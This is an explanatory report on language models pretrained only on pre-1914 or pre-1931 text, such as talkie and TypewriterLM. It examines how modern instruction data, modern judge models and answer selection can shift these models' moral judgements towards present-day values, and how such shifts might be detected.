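# Value contamination from post-training in language models trained only on historical text, and how to detect it

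## What is a historical language model, and what counts as value contamination?

A historical language model is pretrained only on text from before a chosen date, such as the end of 1913 or 1930. Researchers also call these vintage models, time-locked models or History LLMs. Nearly all the larger ones appeared in 2025 and 2026. They interest historians, economists and psychologists as a way to investigate new questions about a period's written culture without the hindsight of present-day models. To make such a model hold a conversation, developers have to train it further after pretraining, usually with help from a present-day model. This post-training can cause value contamination, in which the model's judgements about right and wrong, or about good and bad government, move towards those of the present even though the developers kept present-day text out of pretraining.

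### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, so that the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text receive higher probabilities. Nobody labels the text as true, false, admirable or shameful. The model learns which words tend to follow which, and therefore which opinions tend to follow which questions.

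The cutoff is the date after which no text is meant to enter this phase. Developers choose it partly for convenience. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) set talkie's cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) set theirs in 1913, the last year before the First World War.

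Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a sermon, it writes a second half. Given a question, it may write an answer, but it may just as well write more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into one that follows instructions. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how modern models acquire values, describes the standard recipe as two stages. In the first, instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of requests and good answers, and train the model to produce the answer to each request. In the second, preference tuning, the model writes several answers to one request, a judge picks the best, and training makes similar answers more likely. The judge can be a person but is often another language model, called a judge model.

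Questioning the base model directly, to avoid modern influence from post-training, works badly. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models whether they knew of particular events and in what year each took place. On 719 events from before its cutoff, the base version of talkie gave the correct year and some further correct information in 2.9 per cent of cases. The conversational version, built on the same pretraining, did so in 34.5 per cent. Post-training may have supplied a few of those facts, but most of the gap probably arose because the base model had absorbed the material and did not produce it in reply to a question.

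Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions built on English texts from 1831 to 1930. They first measured how much probability each model gave to an authentic period answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones, and talkie's base version led all the open-weight models they tested. They then let the models write freely. On tasks that asked for a passage suited to a given writer and date, or a line of dialogue for a character in period fiction, the base version scored 12.6 out of 100 and the conversational version scored 32.9.

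A base model's opinions are also hard to determine, because what it writes depends on the voice that the prompt suggests. The opening of an anti-suffrage letter to a newspaper will draw out a different view of votes for women than the opening of a suffragist pamphlet. Researchers can compare the probabilities of rival statements under many different openings, but this doesn't give them a single opinion to attribute to the model. To get a direct answer to a question, they have to use a post-trained model and accept whatever post-training did to it.

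### The main models

Luo and colleagues compared their TypewriterLM with four other historical models. They also described a fifth, Ranke-4B, a family of models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne. These six are discussed most often.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | London texts, 1800–1875 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | British books, 1837–1899 |
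| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | English text from before 1900 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | several, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

Historical language models vary in origin and language. TimeCapsuleLLM began as a hobby project by Hayk Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on 28,035 books from a British Library dataset, about 2.9 billion tokens, according to Willison's *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (2026). Talkie has a modern counterpart for comparison, with the same architecture and training compute but trained on web text. Most of these models use English, though *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes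 a Classical Chinese model with its own cutoff.

These models are all weak by present standards. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, Luo and colleagues found that talkie needed 13 billion parameters to roughly match GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion. Some of that gap comes from the test's modern English, and some from errors in machine transcription of old print. The supply of old text is also finite. No archive holds thousands of well-made exchanges between a user and an assistant from 1913, so the makers of talkie, GPT-1900, Mr. Chatterbox and TypewriterLM all used modern models for some part of post-training.

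### What researchers want from them

The most ambitious proposal comes from the social psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that historical models could act as simulated participants. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models might approximate the psychological responses of populations that nobody can study directly any more. Varnum explained the reasoning in an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Psychologists who study cultural change rely on indirect evidence, such as marriage and divorce records or the words used in books. But modern language models had proved to be fair stand-ins for living respondents. In one study, the results of 70 large survey experiments run on simulated participants correlated at about 0.9 with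 those from real people. A model trained on the writings of another age might do the same for people of that age. Varnum called this forward-looking and speculative, and knew of nobody who had yet run a historical model through modern surveys.

Historians also hope that a model with an early enough cutoff could show how people reasoned while the outcome of events was still open. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that neither a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 nor a modern language model can unlearn that the Second World War followed. For computer science research, Talkie's makers want to measure how well a model predicts events after its cutoff and whether it could arrive at later inventions. They also want to test whether it can learn to write Python from a few examples, even though its training text contains no computer code.

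These uses differ in how much they depend on the model's values. A modern opinion about divorce would do little harm to an experiment on Python, but it would ruin a simulated survey, because the answers would reflect the attitudes of the 2020s instead of those of the period. A randomised experiment by Yakura and colleagues depended on the model's values directly. Its 240 participants had to predict whether their assigned model, either talkie or the modern GPT-5.5, would judge morally contested situations as good, bad or neither. Afterwards, the talkie group was less inclined than the GPT-5.5 group to see people of the past as more moral than people today. Because the talkie group learned from a tuned model's moral judgements, any change post-training had made to those judgements would also have changed the group's picture of 1930. Yakura and colleagues therefore require the knowledge boundary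 to hold in the system people use, not only in the base model.

### Why not simply instruct a modern model?

Pretraining is expensive, and a present-day model will write in the style of 1913 on request. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well this works. They worried that a modern model would carry present-day "knowledge, assumptions, styles, or norms" into contexts where they do not belong.

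The researchers first tested style. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same manner, after either one example or twenty. For comparison, they used GPT-1914, their own small model with 774 million parameters, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. A third model, trained to guess publication dates, dated all the continuations. The researchers compared the distribution of guessed dates with the distribution for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help, and the third model dated most of GPT-4o's prose to the twenty-first century.

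Fine-tuning, or further training the modern model on period text, did much better on this measure. After training on about two thousand passages paired with their continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.002. But a date-guesser can rely on surface features, so the researchers turned to human readers and harder material, using 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Others described places outside Europe in racial generalities then common in print. Expert readers judged 48 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, 64 per cent of GPT-4o's, and 80 per cent of those from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. They found the work very hard and struggled to decide, among other things, how ethnocentric a plausible answer for 1914 should be.

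The last experiment avoided that question by asking experts to pick the one genuine passage from four unlabelled answers. They chose the genuine passage 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent for each. The fine-tuned model fooled experts fairly often, but much less often than a perfect imitation would. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation of historical perspectives may need pretraining on period text. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) supports this conclusion with evidence from linguistics. Models trained from scratch on separate periods respected the divisions between those periods better than fine-tuned models did.

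The human tests mixed facts, style and attitude, so they do not show how much of the remaining gap was due to values, and they used models from 2024. On the newer *Chronologic* benchmark, Underwood and colleagues found that prompted frontier models now match the style of a requested date closely, with GPT-6 usually within four years of the target, and that they far outscored talkie in free writing. The best of them still scored only about 72 on the writing tasks, on a scale that puts the average genuine answer at 90. They exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. Women in their period fiction, for instance, can become excessively pious. Prompting a modern model may therefore caricature past values, whereas a tuned historical model's values may drift towards ours. Underwood and colleagues think that self-conscious modern models may well produce the first convincing historical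 chatbots. For research into how probable a statement was in the writing of a period, they still see a place for models trained on that writing.

### What post-training can add

Training from scratch on old text addresses modern material in pretraining but not in post-training. Levine and colleagues decided against ready-made instruction data for talkie because it would bring in anachronistic knowledge, an anachronistic style, and modern expectations of how a chat assistant behaves. Modern values are a fourth kind of contamination, since they can enter even when the other three do not.

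Later facts are the easiest form of contamination to picture. Suppose a historical model is trained on encyclopedias that attribute beriberi to a fungus, then post-trained on an example answer, written by a modern model, that attributes it to poor diet. The historical model has now learned the later explanation and will repeat it.

An early version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, picked up a modern style from preference tuning. It spoke in listicles, the numbered lists of short points common on websites. Its developers cited this as a sign that feedback from a modern judge model inevitably shapes the result.

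People's expectations of an assistant are more about how it behaves than how it words its answers. According to the slides of *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, post-training gave modern chatbots direct, conversational answers in a helpful, concise style. A letter-writer of 1910 might instead have snubbed an impertinent question or asked who wanted to know. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens remark that no authentic conversation exists between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914, so anyone who builds one has no period standard to follow and has to invent some of its manners.

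*Timeo Danaos* (2026), a short preprint by an independent researcher, looks at modern values in the conversational version of talkie. The researcher questioned the model about the Catholic Church and liberal democracy, and reports that it judged the relationship between them by a framework that belongs to the years after the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965). The preprint relies on two tests of one model, and its claim that such a framework cannot come from text written before 1931 is open to dispute. It is still a useful illustration because the suspected contamination is a judgment about what the Church's attitude to democracy ought to be, rather than a fact about the council or a turn of phrase. A writer could express that judgment entirely in the vocabulary of 1930.

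### Value contamination and pretraining leakage

The title of *Timeo Danaos* also includes the phrase "value contamination through post-training". A workable definition of value contamination is a shift in a model's evaluative answers caused by present-day preferences that enter through post-training. An evaluative answer takes a stance (for, against or neither) on a question of worth or duty. One such question is whether women should vote, as opposed to a factual question such as what year they first voted in New Zealand.

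The definition requires a shift, so a modern-sounding answer counts only if it differs from what the model would have given, or made probable, before post-training. The shift must also come from present-day preferences, which excludes changes that come from period sources. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, describes a change of this kind in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. Talkie's makers drew part of its instruction data from old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, one of them from 1859, and Breen thinks this shifted the chat persona from the 1920s towards the late Victorian period. If he is right, post-training changed the model's outlook considerably, but in the opposite direction from contamination.

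The last part of the definition, the route, separates value contamination from pretraining leakage, which is text from after the cutoff that enters the pretraining data by mistake. In a well-known case, talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and generated an answer that named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal legislation. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering of the corpus, which can let in modern documents with wrong dates and old books with introductions or footnotes by later editors. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues, which can list a journal under its first year. Later volumes of a journal that started before 1913 can then pass the date filter. In an account of talkie, Willison lists later text in the corpus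 and the use of modern models in fine-tuning as separate hazards.

Leakage can carry values as well as facts. A 1970s introduction to a colonial memoir, for example, would probably contain judgements about empire as well as dates. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have absorbed post-1913 social values in this way, and that these are difficult to detect because someone would have to elicit specific answers and assess them. A present-day judgement in a tuned model may therefore come from leaked text or from post-training. In principle, researchers can distinguish the two by examining the base model, because leaked text affects it before post-training begins.

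### No single "view of 1930"

An answer can only be called a shift relative to a starting point, which is hard to fix for historical models. A model whose training text ends in 1930 does not necessarily answer as if it were 1930. When Breen asked talkie who the current president was, it once named Mr. Buchanan and expected Mr. Lincoln to succeed him, which would put the conversation at about 1860. He also asked a hundred fresh instances of the model what year it was, and the median answer was again around 1860. The etiquette manuals may be partly responsible, since Breen was using the chat version and thought the base model knew the 1920s perfectly well. But the corpora also cover long periods. TypewriterLM's runs from 1700 to 1913, with most of its text from the nineteenth century, so the same model learns from a pamphlet written before the abolition of the slave trade and an editorial on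 the Parliament Act of 1911.

People living at the same time also disagreed with one another. Underwood and colleagues observe in *Chronologic* that people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people in 2026 do, so many questions in their benchmark specify a particular writer or social position. One question asks how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, the British politician and historian, was to the rise of Western education in India. The reference answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, who held that Indians had introduced it and had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay wrote his famous minute on education. An 1882 report by a colonial government commission gave the credit to Macaulay. Both views are authentic and fall within talkie's period. Readers today will probably find Basu's more congenial, and might mistake it for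 a modern view if a chatbot expressed it.

The same holds for many questions on which opinion has since moved. Mary Wollstonecraft argued for the education of women in 1792 and John Stuart Mill for their legal equality in 1869, and abolitionists, pacifists and critics of empire all published at length. A historical model that condemns colonial rule may be repeating one of these critics, but post-training may still be responsible for how often it does so. Suppose that, across a range of prompts, one in ten of a base model's continuations condemns colonial rule, and that after tuning seven in ten of its answers do. Tuning has made a minority view the usual one. This is reweighting, which makes a view already present in the historical text more likely than the text made it. Introduction, by contrast, adds a view that the historical text did not contain. Both count as value contamination when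 present-day preferences are the cause.

Even the example's figure of one in ten describes only what was printed. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives, with their biases of literacy, genre and preservation, and do not simulate past minds or populations. The paper separates claims about texts, discourse and populations so that researchers can see which of them a model can support. Varnum concedes much of the point, since the people whose writing survives were mostly educated and well placed, and suggests reweighting responses by social class as a partial remedy. When Breen asked seventy instances of talkie about their age, profession and home, the replies overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number gave London as home. The baseline for value contamination is therefore what the historical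 text makes likely, which may differ from what most people alive at the time believed.

The argument in *Timeo Danaos* works only if nothing printed in English before 1931 expresses a favourable modern view of the Church and democracy. But liberal Catholics had been arguing since the 1830s that the Church was compatible with political liberty, and some of that literature may well be in talkie's corpus. If so, post-training can at most have made talkie present the view of a nineteenth-century Catholic minority as that of the whole Church.

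## How do instruction examples bring present-day values into the model?

Historical archives contain almost none of the example exchanges that instruction tuning needs. In a Hacker News discussion of the Ranke-4B models of Göttlich and colleagues, a commenter who had taught nineteenth-century history explained that even the good transcripts of Victorian speech mostly record formal occasions, such as trials and parliamentary debates, and that nearly all everyday talk has been lost. Developers therefore have to write, extract or assemble the examples themselves, deciding in the 2020s what a user might ask and what a good reply looks like. Those decisions can introduce present-day values even when every fact and word in the examples predates the cutoff.

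### What one example teaches

Developers take a request x and an example answer y, and adjust the model's parameters to lower the quantity

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The sum grows with how improbable the model found each token, given the request and the tokens before it. In the usual recipe only the answer's tokens count towards the sum, and the request just sets the conditions. Nothing in the formula separates a fact from a judgement. A token that approves of something moves the parameters in the same way as a token that names a river. Because the same parameters serve every topic, answers to questions outside the examples can change too.

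Suppose a modern model writes conversations for a Victorian chatbot, and in one of them a father asks whether he should let his daughter study medicine. The chatbot replies that a young lady of ability ought to follow her calling, that his anxieties are natural, and that he should speak openly with her about her hopes. This reply makes the daughter's own wishes the deciding consideration, whereas many advisers of 1880 would have started from duty, health or her prospects of marriage. A historian checking for factual errors or modern vocabulary would find little to object to, because a few women had qualified as doctors in Britain and the United States by the 1860s, and "calling" is a period word.

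The choice of question also matters. Here the modern writer picked a young person's ambition and a parent's doubts, and presented them as a decision a sensible man might want advice on. A different writer could have had the father ask how to cure his daughter of an unwomanly ambition. If thousands of requests resemble the first version, the model is repeatedly trained to treat family disputes as matters of individual choice. Period sources are slanted too. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists etiquette manuals among the sources for talkie's instruction pairs, and such manuals explain how to follow a rule but seldom discuss whether it is just.

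Hedges and refusals can change a model's stance without giving it any modern opinion. Suppose the historical text on Irish Home Rule mostly takes a side, but the example answers on political subjects only list considerations for both sides. The tuned model may then answer "neither" where its sources would have made "for" or "against" likely. This shifts its evaluative answers towards a present-day norm about how assistants should treat politics, without teaching it anything new about Ireland. Refusals remove the answer altogether. Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future releases of TypewriterLM, because the model may generate content that readers today find offensive. Training it on example conversations in which it declines to answer would change its judgements, whereas a filter outside the model would not. Göttlich and colleagues prefer to leave the racism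 and misogyny of their sources in Ranke-4B's answers, as material for study, and to give access only to researchers.

Omissions are the hardest of these influences to notice, because no single example reveals them. The reply to the father doesn't mention what a daughter owes her parents, but a Victorian adviser might have left that out too. If none of thirty thousand replies mentions filial duty, however, the model learns to leave it out of advice.

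### Answers written freely by a modern model

Willison recounts that Venturella first tried to tune Mr. Chatterbox on plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they yielded too few pairs. He then extracted dialogue from the Victorian books themselves, with poor results. A line of dialogue in a novel replies to another character mid-scene, so it is probably a bad example of how to answer a stranger's question. He succeeded when he had two present-day models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write synthetic conversations.

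Venturella's model card describes the vocabulary and ideas of Mr. Chatterbox as "formed exclusively from nineteenth-century literature", with no training inputs from after 1899. Willison thinks the synthetic conversations dilute that claim. For values, they may do more than dilute it, because modern models wrote the only examples of how the finished chatbot should behave. When Willison asked how to behave at dinner, Mr. Chatterbox answered that such trivialities should hardly occupy him. The haughtiness might come from the Victorian books or from a present-day model's idea of a Victorian gentleman. The model is so small, and its answers so loosely connected, that it would be hard to get a consistent opinion from it to compare with the books.

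GPT-1900 is a more capable model. According to Luo and colleagues, its developer also tuned it on answers that a modern model wrote freely, with no restriction on vocabulary. Present-day values can then enter by every route, because the modern model can pick the considerations, weigh them and decide how firmly to conclude. An instruction to write in the style of 1900 affects only the wording.

The developer of GPT-1900 deliberately filtered opinions out of the instruction data for one version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Its model card describes a set of conversations with "strong opinions, political positions, and period-inappropriate moral judgments removed", which left 32,489 pairs. This version is the foundation for a series of models that reason about physics, and the developer wanted scientific inquiry without editorial commentary. Before the tuning, the base model had extra pretraining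 on physics texts from before 1905. The tuning took 44 steps, or parameter updates.

"Period-inappropriate" is ambiguous. Read literally, it means inappropriate to the period, so the filter would have removed modern moral judgements from the synthetic conversations. That would be a sensible defence against value contamination. It could also mean typical of the period but now considered inappropriate, in which case the filter would have removed the period's own judgements. The word "safe" in the version's name slightly favours the second reading. On the card, the developer does not explain who or what did the filtering or publish any test of the model's opinions.

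On either reading, the filter also removed strong opinions and political positions, whatever their date. This may have had little effect on the model's values. With no examples of how to answer a moral question, the tuned model might fall back on what it absorbed in pretraining, which is what a historian would want. Or it might carry the even tone of 32,489 conversations without strong opinions over to subjects on which writers of the 1890s expressed strong opinions. These two outcomes would produce different answers to a question about, say, the annexation of the Transvaal, so comparing this version with one tuned on the unfiltered conversations could show which occurred. The difference hardly matters for a model meant to solve physics problems, but it would matter a great deal for simulated survey respondents, because if tuning made them reluctant to take political positions, that reluctance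 would not be evidence about people in 1900.

### Ranke-4B and "uncontaminated bootstrapping"

In the description published with their code, Göttlich and colleagues commit to developing chatbots "while minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining", an approach they call "uncontaminated bootstrapping". Normative judgements are judgements about what ought to be, so this commitment concerns values, whereas a promise to exclude later knowledge would concern only facts. The word "minimizing" implies that some interference will remain.

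On the political-economy blog Broadstreet, Göttlich and colleagues are more definite about the data. They say they pretrain and fine-tune only on texts available before each cutoff, and that the resulting models reproduce a period's beliefs, uncertainties and normative judgements more reliably. They seem to be comparing these models with the ones they describe just before, which are modern models prompted to respond as if in a particular year, but the post gives no figures for the comparison. The claim is plausible given what Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found when they tested prompted models, but outperforming a prompted modern model is a fairly low standard for a model that is supposed to be uncontaminated.

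Another account of the tuning seems to conflict with this one. When a reader in the Hacker News discussion asked how the team had produced the conversations, a second reader linked to the team's release notes and summarized the method as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". This is a stranger's six-word paraphrase, so it is weak evidence, and it may not contradict the blog post. GPT-5 could have written the questions while the answers came from old texts, or it could have selected and tidied passages that already read like answers. In both cases the developers could fairly describe the answers as period text, but a present-day model would still have determined which questions the chatbot learned to answer or which passages it learned from. If GPT-5 wrote the answers themselves, Ranke-4B belongs with GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox, and "being careful" means careful prompting.

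Göttlich described a safeguard in that discussion. He and his colleagues discard documents of doubtful date, use the latest date when several are possible, and check during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and none from after it. A model could pass that check and still have picked up its opinions from GPT-5.

Readers had different impressions of the published sample answers. The former history teacher thought they definitely sounded like a Victorian-era writer and suspected they drew heavily on the pretraining text. Another commenter found them bolder than a commercial chatbot's answers but tame compared with opinions common at the time. Both could be right, because the teacher was mostly judging the voice and the commenter the views. The tameness might come from the tuning, or equally from the sources, because published books and newspapers were more restrained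 than their readers. A reader can't choose between these explanations without the base model's answers or probabilities on the same questions.

### How TypewriterLM grounds its answers in old text

Luo and colleagues published a much fuller account of their method for TypewriterLM. They hold that neither human annotators nor frontier models can safely write a historical model's answers, because both would inject modern information and perspectives. Removing references to later events is not enough, and neither is asking a modern model to write in period style, because modern habits persist in the overall distribution of words. So they take the answers from old documents and use a mechanical rule to restrict the answers' vocabulary.

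Let p be a passage from before 1914, V(p) the set of words that occur in it, and A a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou", along with auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and pronouns. A program accepts an answer y only if every word in y belongs to

V(p) ∪ A,

that is, to the passage's vocabulary or to the list. Any number in the answer must also occur in the passage. The program makes small allowances for grammatical endings and for damage from machine transcription, such as words split across a page break or run together, as long as it can derive the repaired word from the passage. It throws out every answer that breaks the rule.

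In an invented example, a passage contains the sentence "It is not the duty of the State to feed the children of the idle." The program accepts the answer "It is not the duty of the State to feed the idle." It rejects "The State has no responsibility for child poverty", which is fairly close to the passage in meaning, only because "responsibility" and "poverty" are neither in the passage nor among the function words.

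Luo and colleagues built two sets of examples under this rule. For the first, History-LIMA, they generated candidates and had a language model rank them by the quality of the answer and by whether it made sense without the surrounding page. They kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus, a present-day model from Anthropic, then wrote an instruction to fit each answer, and human annotators reviewed the results for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. The researchers also added 30 longer dialogues. Fifteen came from catechisms and from literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and the other 15 came from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the assistant's part taken word for word from the speeches. The catechisms and debates carry strong values, but those values come from the historical sources.

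The second set, History-SelfInstruct, is far larger. Luo and colleagues had a model write questions for fixed answers, whereas developers who need synthetic data normally have a model write answers to questions. They fine-tuned TypewriterLM's own base model on the 1,000 seed examples to produce a question from a given answer, then used it to write questions for a large collection of grounded answers. A language model judged whether each question and answer were coherent together, and 287,860 pairs passed.

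The researchers trained a separate version of TypewriterLM on each set, making fifteen passes over the small one and a single pass over the large one. They kept the tuning light to limit drift from the pretrained model, and kept the first set small partly for the same reason. Their measurements suggest that the size of the set was a poor guide to drift. On short modern descriptions of events from before its cutoff, the base model scored 1.235 bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. The version tuned on 287,860 pairs scored almost the same, at 1.227, while the version tuned on the small set scored 1.958. These figures don't measure values, but they show that a thousand or so examples, repeated often enough, can change a model's predictions a great deal, so any slant in those examples deserves attention.

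### What the grounding cost

GPT-1900 is the natural comparison for ability, since a modern model wrote its example answers without restriction. Luo and colleagues selected 376 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests, that a model with purely historical knowledge could plausibly answer. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two models' answers in pairs, with the order swapped to offset any preference for the answer shown first. TypewriterLM won 46.5 per cent of comparisons against GPT-1900 when tuned on the small set and 42.0 per cent when tuned on the large one. With 376 prompts the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the result for the small set is compatible with a draw, but the result for the large set shows a real, moderate disadvantage.

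Luo and colleagues also used IFEval, which consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. On 263 suitable prompts, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of four measures. Compared with the conversational version of talkie, the TypewriterLM version tuned on the large set did significantly worse on one measure, and the version tuned on the small set did significantly worse on all four. They conclude that grounded tuning, without unrestricted modern answers, can keep a model able to follow instructions.

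That conclusion is reasonable, but TypewriterLM started with an advantage. It is more than twice the size of GPT-1900, and its base model scored higher on a test of school science, with 43.3 per cent against 36.7 on the easier questions. A model that much larger should have scored higher after tuning too, so the grounding may have cancelled out its advantage. The two models also differ in their pretraining text and number of examples, and no experiment has tuned the same base model both ways. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers, may also give higher scores to those that resemble the answers of present-day assistants, as GPT-1900's training examples did and TypewriterLM's did not. Some of the apparent loss of ability would then be a difference in style. The gap disappeared on IFEval, which does not depend on a judge's preferences, but the 263 prompts used are too few to rule out a modest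 gap.

### Can old words carry a modern selection?

Luo and colleagues want grounding to preserve the period's patterns of meaning as well as its words and style. The rule helps by making it much harder to introduce new views. Many present-day judgements depend on terms that no one used before 1914 or that had a different meaning then, and an answer confined to V(p) ∪ A cannot contain a term its passage lacks. The rule also keeps out much of the stock phrasing that modern assistants use to hedge and reassure.

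The rule restricts which words an answer may use but not how it combines them, so an answer can still contradict its source passage. For example, removing "not" from the sentence about feeding the children of the idle gives "It is the duty of the State to feed the children of the idle". This reverses the meaning but passes the vocabulary check, because every word appears in the passage. There is no sign that TypewriterLM's pipeline produced reversals like this, and a procedure that stays close to its sources should rarely do so.

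Selection is a more serious worry because it can introduce present-day values even when nobody has altered the answers. For the father's question, the corpus might hold two authentic passages printed in 1874. In one, a physician argues that a girl has only so much strength, and that studying anatomy takes strength from her future children. In the other, a schoolmistress replies that women who are allowed to sit up all night with the sick for no pay are surely strong enough to prescribe for them by day for a fee. These passages are invented, but they reflect a real dispute in the *Fortnightly Review* that year, in which Henry Maudsley, a leading psychiatrist, and Elizabeth Garrett Anderson, a physician, argued over women's higher education and health.

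Both passages yield answers that satisfy the vocabulary rule. A judge model then scores the answers for quality and for how well they stand alone. The schoolmistress's answer scores higher because her argument is complete and persuasive in two lines. The physician's answer relies on a theory of limited bodily energy that he does not explain and that a present-day model associates with error. The judge keeps her answer and drops his, so the historical model learns only her reply to the question "Are women fit for the practice of medicine?", which a modern model supplied. The reply's wording and opinion both date from 1874, but a present-day model selected that opinion over the physician's.

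Repeated over many passages, the choice changes the balance of views. Suppose that 900 passages oppose women doctors and 100 support them, and that the judge keeps 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. The training set then holds 180 answers against and 60 in favour, and the share in favour has risen from 10 per cent to 25. In general,

odds after selection = odds before selection × (rate of keeping supporters ÷ rate of keeping opponents).

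Here the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3. This is reweighting in its purest form.

The rates could differ even if the judge model had no leaning on the question of women doctors. People have little need to argue for a custom that nearly everyone follows, so its defenders mention it in passing or take it for granted. Reformers have to make their full case to readers who disagree, so their writing probably contains more self-contained answers with reasons. A judge that rewards such answers will favour the reformers of any period, and later generations often came to agree with the reformers whose work libraries kept and scanned. This would still be value contamination, because a present-day preference about the form of a good answer would have changed the model's stance.

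No one has measured whether this happened to TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues do not name the models that acted as judges or report a breakdown of the kept pairs by topic or stance. Their annotators checked the seed examples for historical incoherence and leaked knowledge. The schoolmistress's answer would pass both checks, and so would every other answer in a lopsided set, because each is authentic on its own. Detecting this selection requires comparing what the judges kept with what they rejected.

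Present-day values can also enter through the choice of questions. The schoolmistress's words could answer either "Are women fit for the practice of medicine?" or "What do the friends of women's education say to the doctors?" With the first question, the model learns to assert her view as its own, while with the second it learns to report one side's view. Claude Opus made choices of this kind for 1,000 passages. The question generator learned from them and was used to produce 287,860 pairs, about 288 for every seed passage.

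The total effect may be modest. The question generator began as a historical base model, so the questions it writes should reflect the nineteenth century as well as Claude. The books behind the corpus also cover science, law and other subjects, and a judge's moral preferences can hardly affect which account of a river or a beetle it keeps. This kind of pipeline should let in less contamination than one in which a modern model writes both sides of the conversation. How much less depends on the ratio of keeping rates on contested questions, which could be close to one.

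Developers need a judge because a passage taken at random from a scanned book usually makes a bad answer, as Venturella found with his extracted dialogue. But they could save the rejected passages, classify both groups by stance on a list of disputed questions, and resample the kept passages until the mix of stances matches that of the original pool. The physician's answer, including its awkward theory, would then go back into the training set.

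## How does preference tuning with a modern judge change the model's values?

In preference tuning, the historical model writes the candidate answers itself, and the modern judge only picks the better ones. This stage therefore generally introduces fewer opinions that the historical text never contained than instruction tuning does. However, if the text contained an opinion as a minority view, a mild but steady preference in the judge can make it the model's usual answer.

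### How talkie learned to converse

Levine and colleagues post-trained talkie in three stages. The first was instruction tuning on requests and answers drawn from old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. An encyclopedia entry already resembles an answer, so this stage could teach a simple chat format while keeping the content old.

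Recipes and definitions don't teach a model to summarise a document or to keep track of a conversation over several turns. The developers therefore generated artificial requests for these tasks, had talkie answer them, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers. They then trained talkie on the judgements using online direct preference optimization. On requests kept out of training, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

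Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied both the training signal and the rating, so the rise in the rating shows that talkie learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Much of the rise is probably real ability, but the rating doesn't distinguish ability from conformity to the judge's preferences.

The developers finished with another round of instruction tuning, on multi-turn conversations between talkie and a second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used rejection sampling, which means generating more conversations than needed and discarding the worse ones. The short note by talkie-lm on the chat model omits this round, and the announcement describes the chat model as built without modern chat transcripts. Levine and colleagues presumably mean ready-made collections of transcripts, since one of the two speakers in these conversations was a model from 2026.

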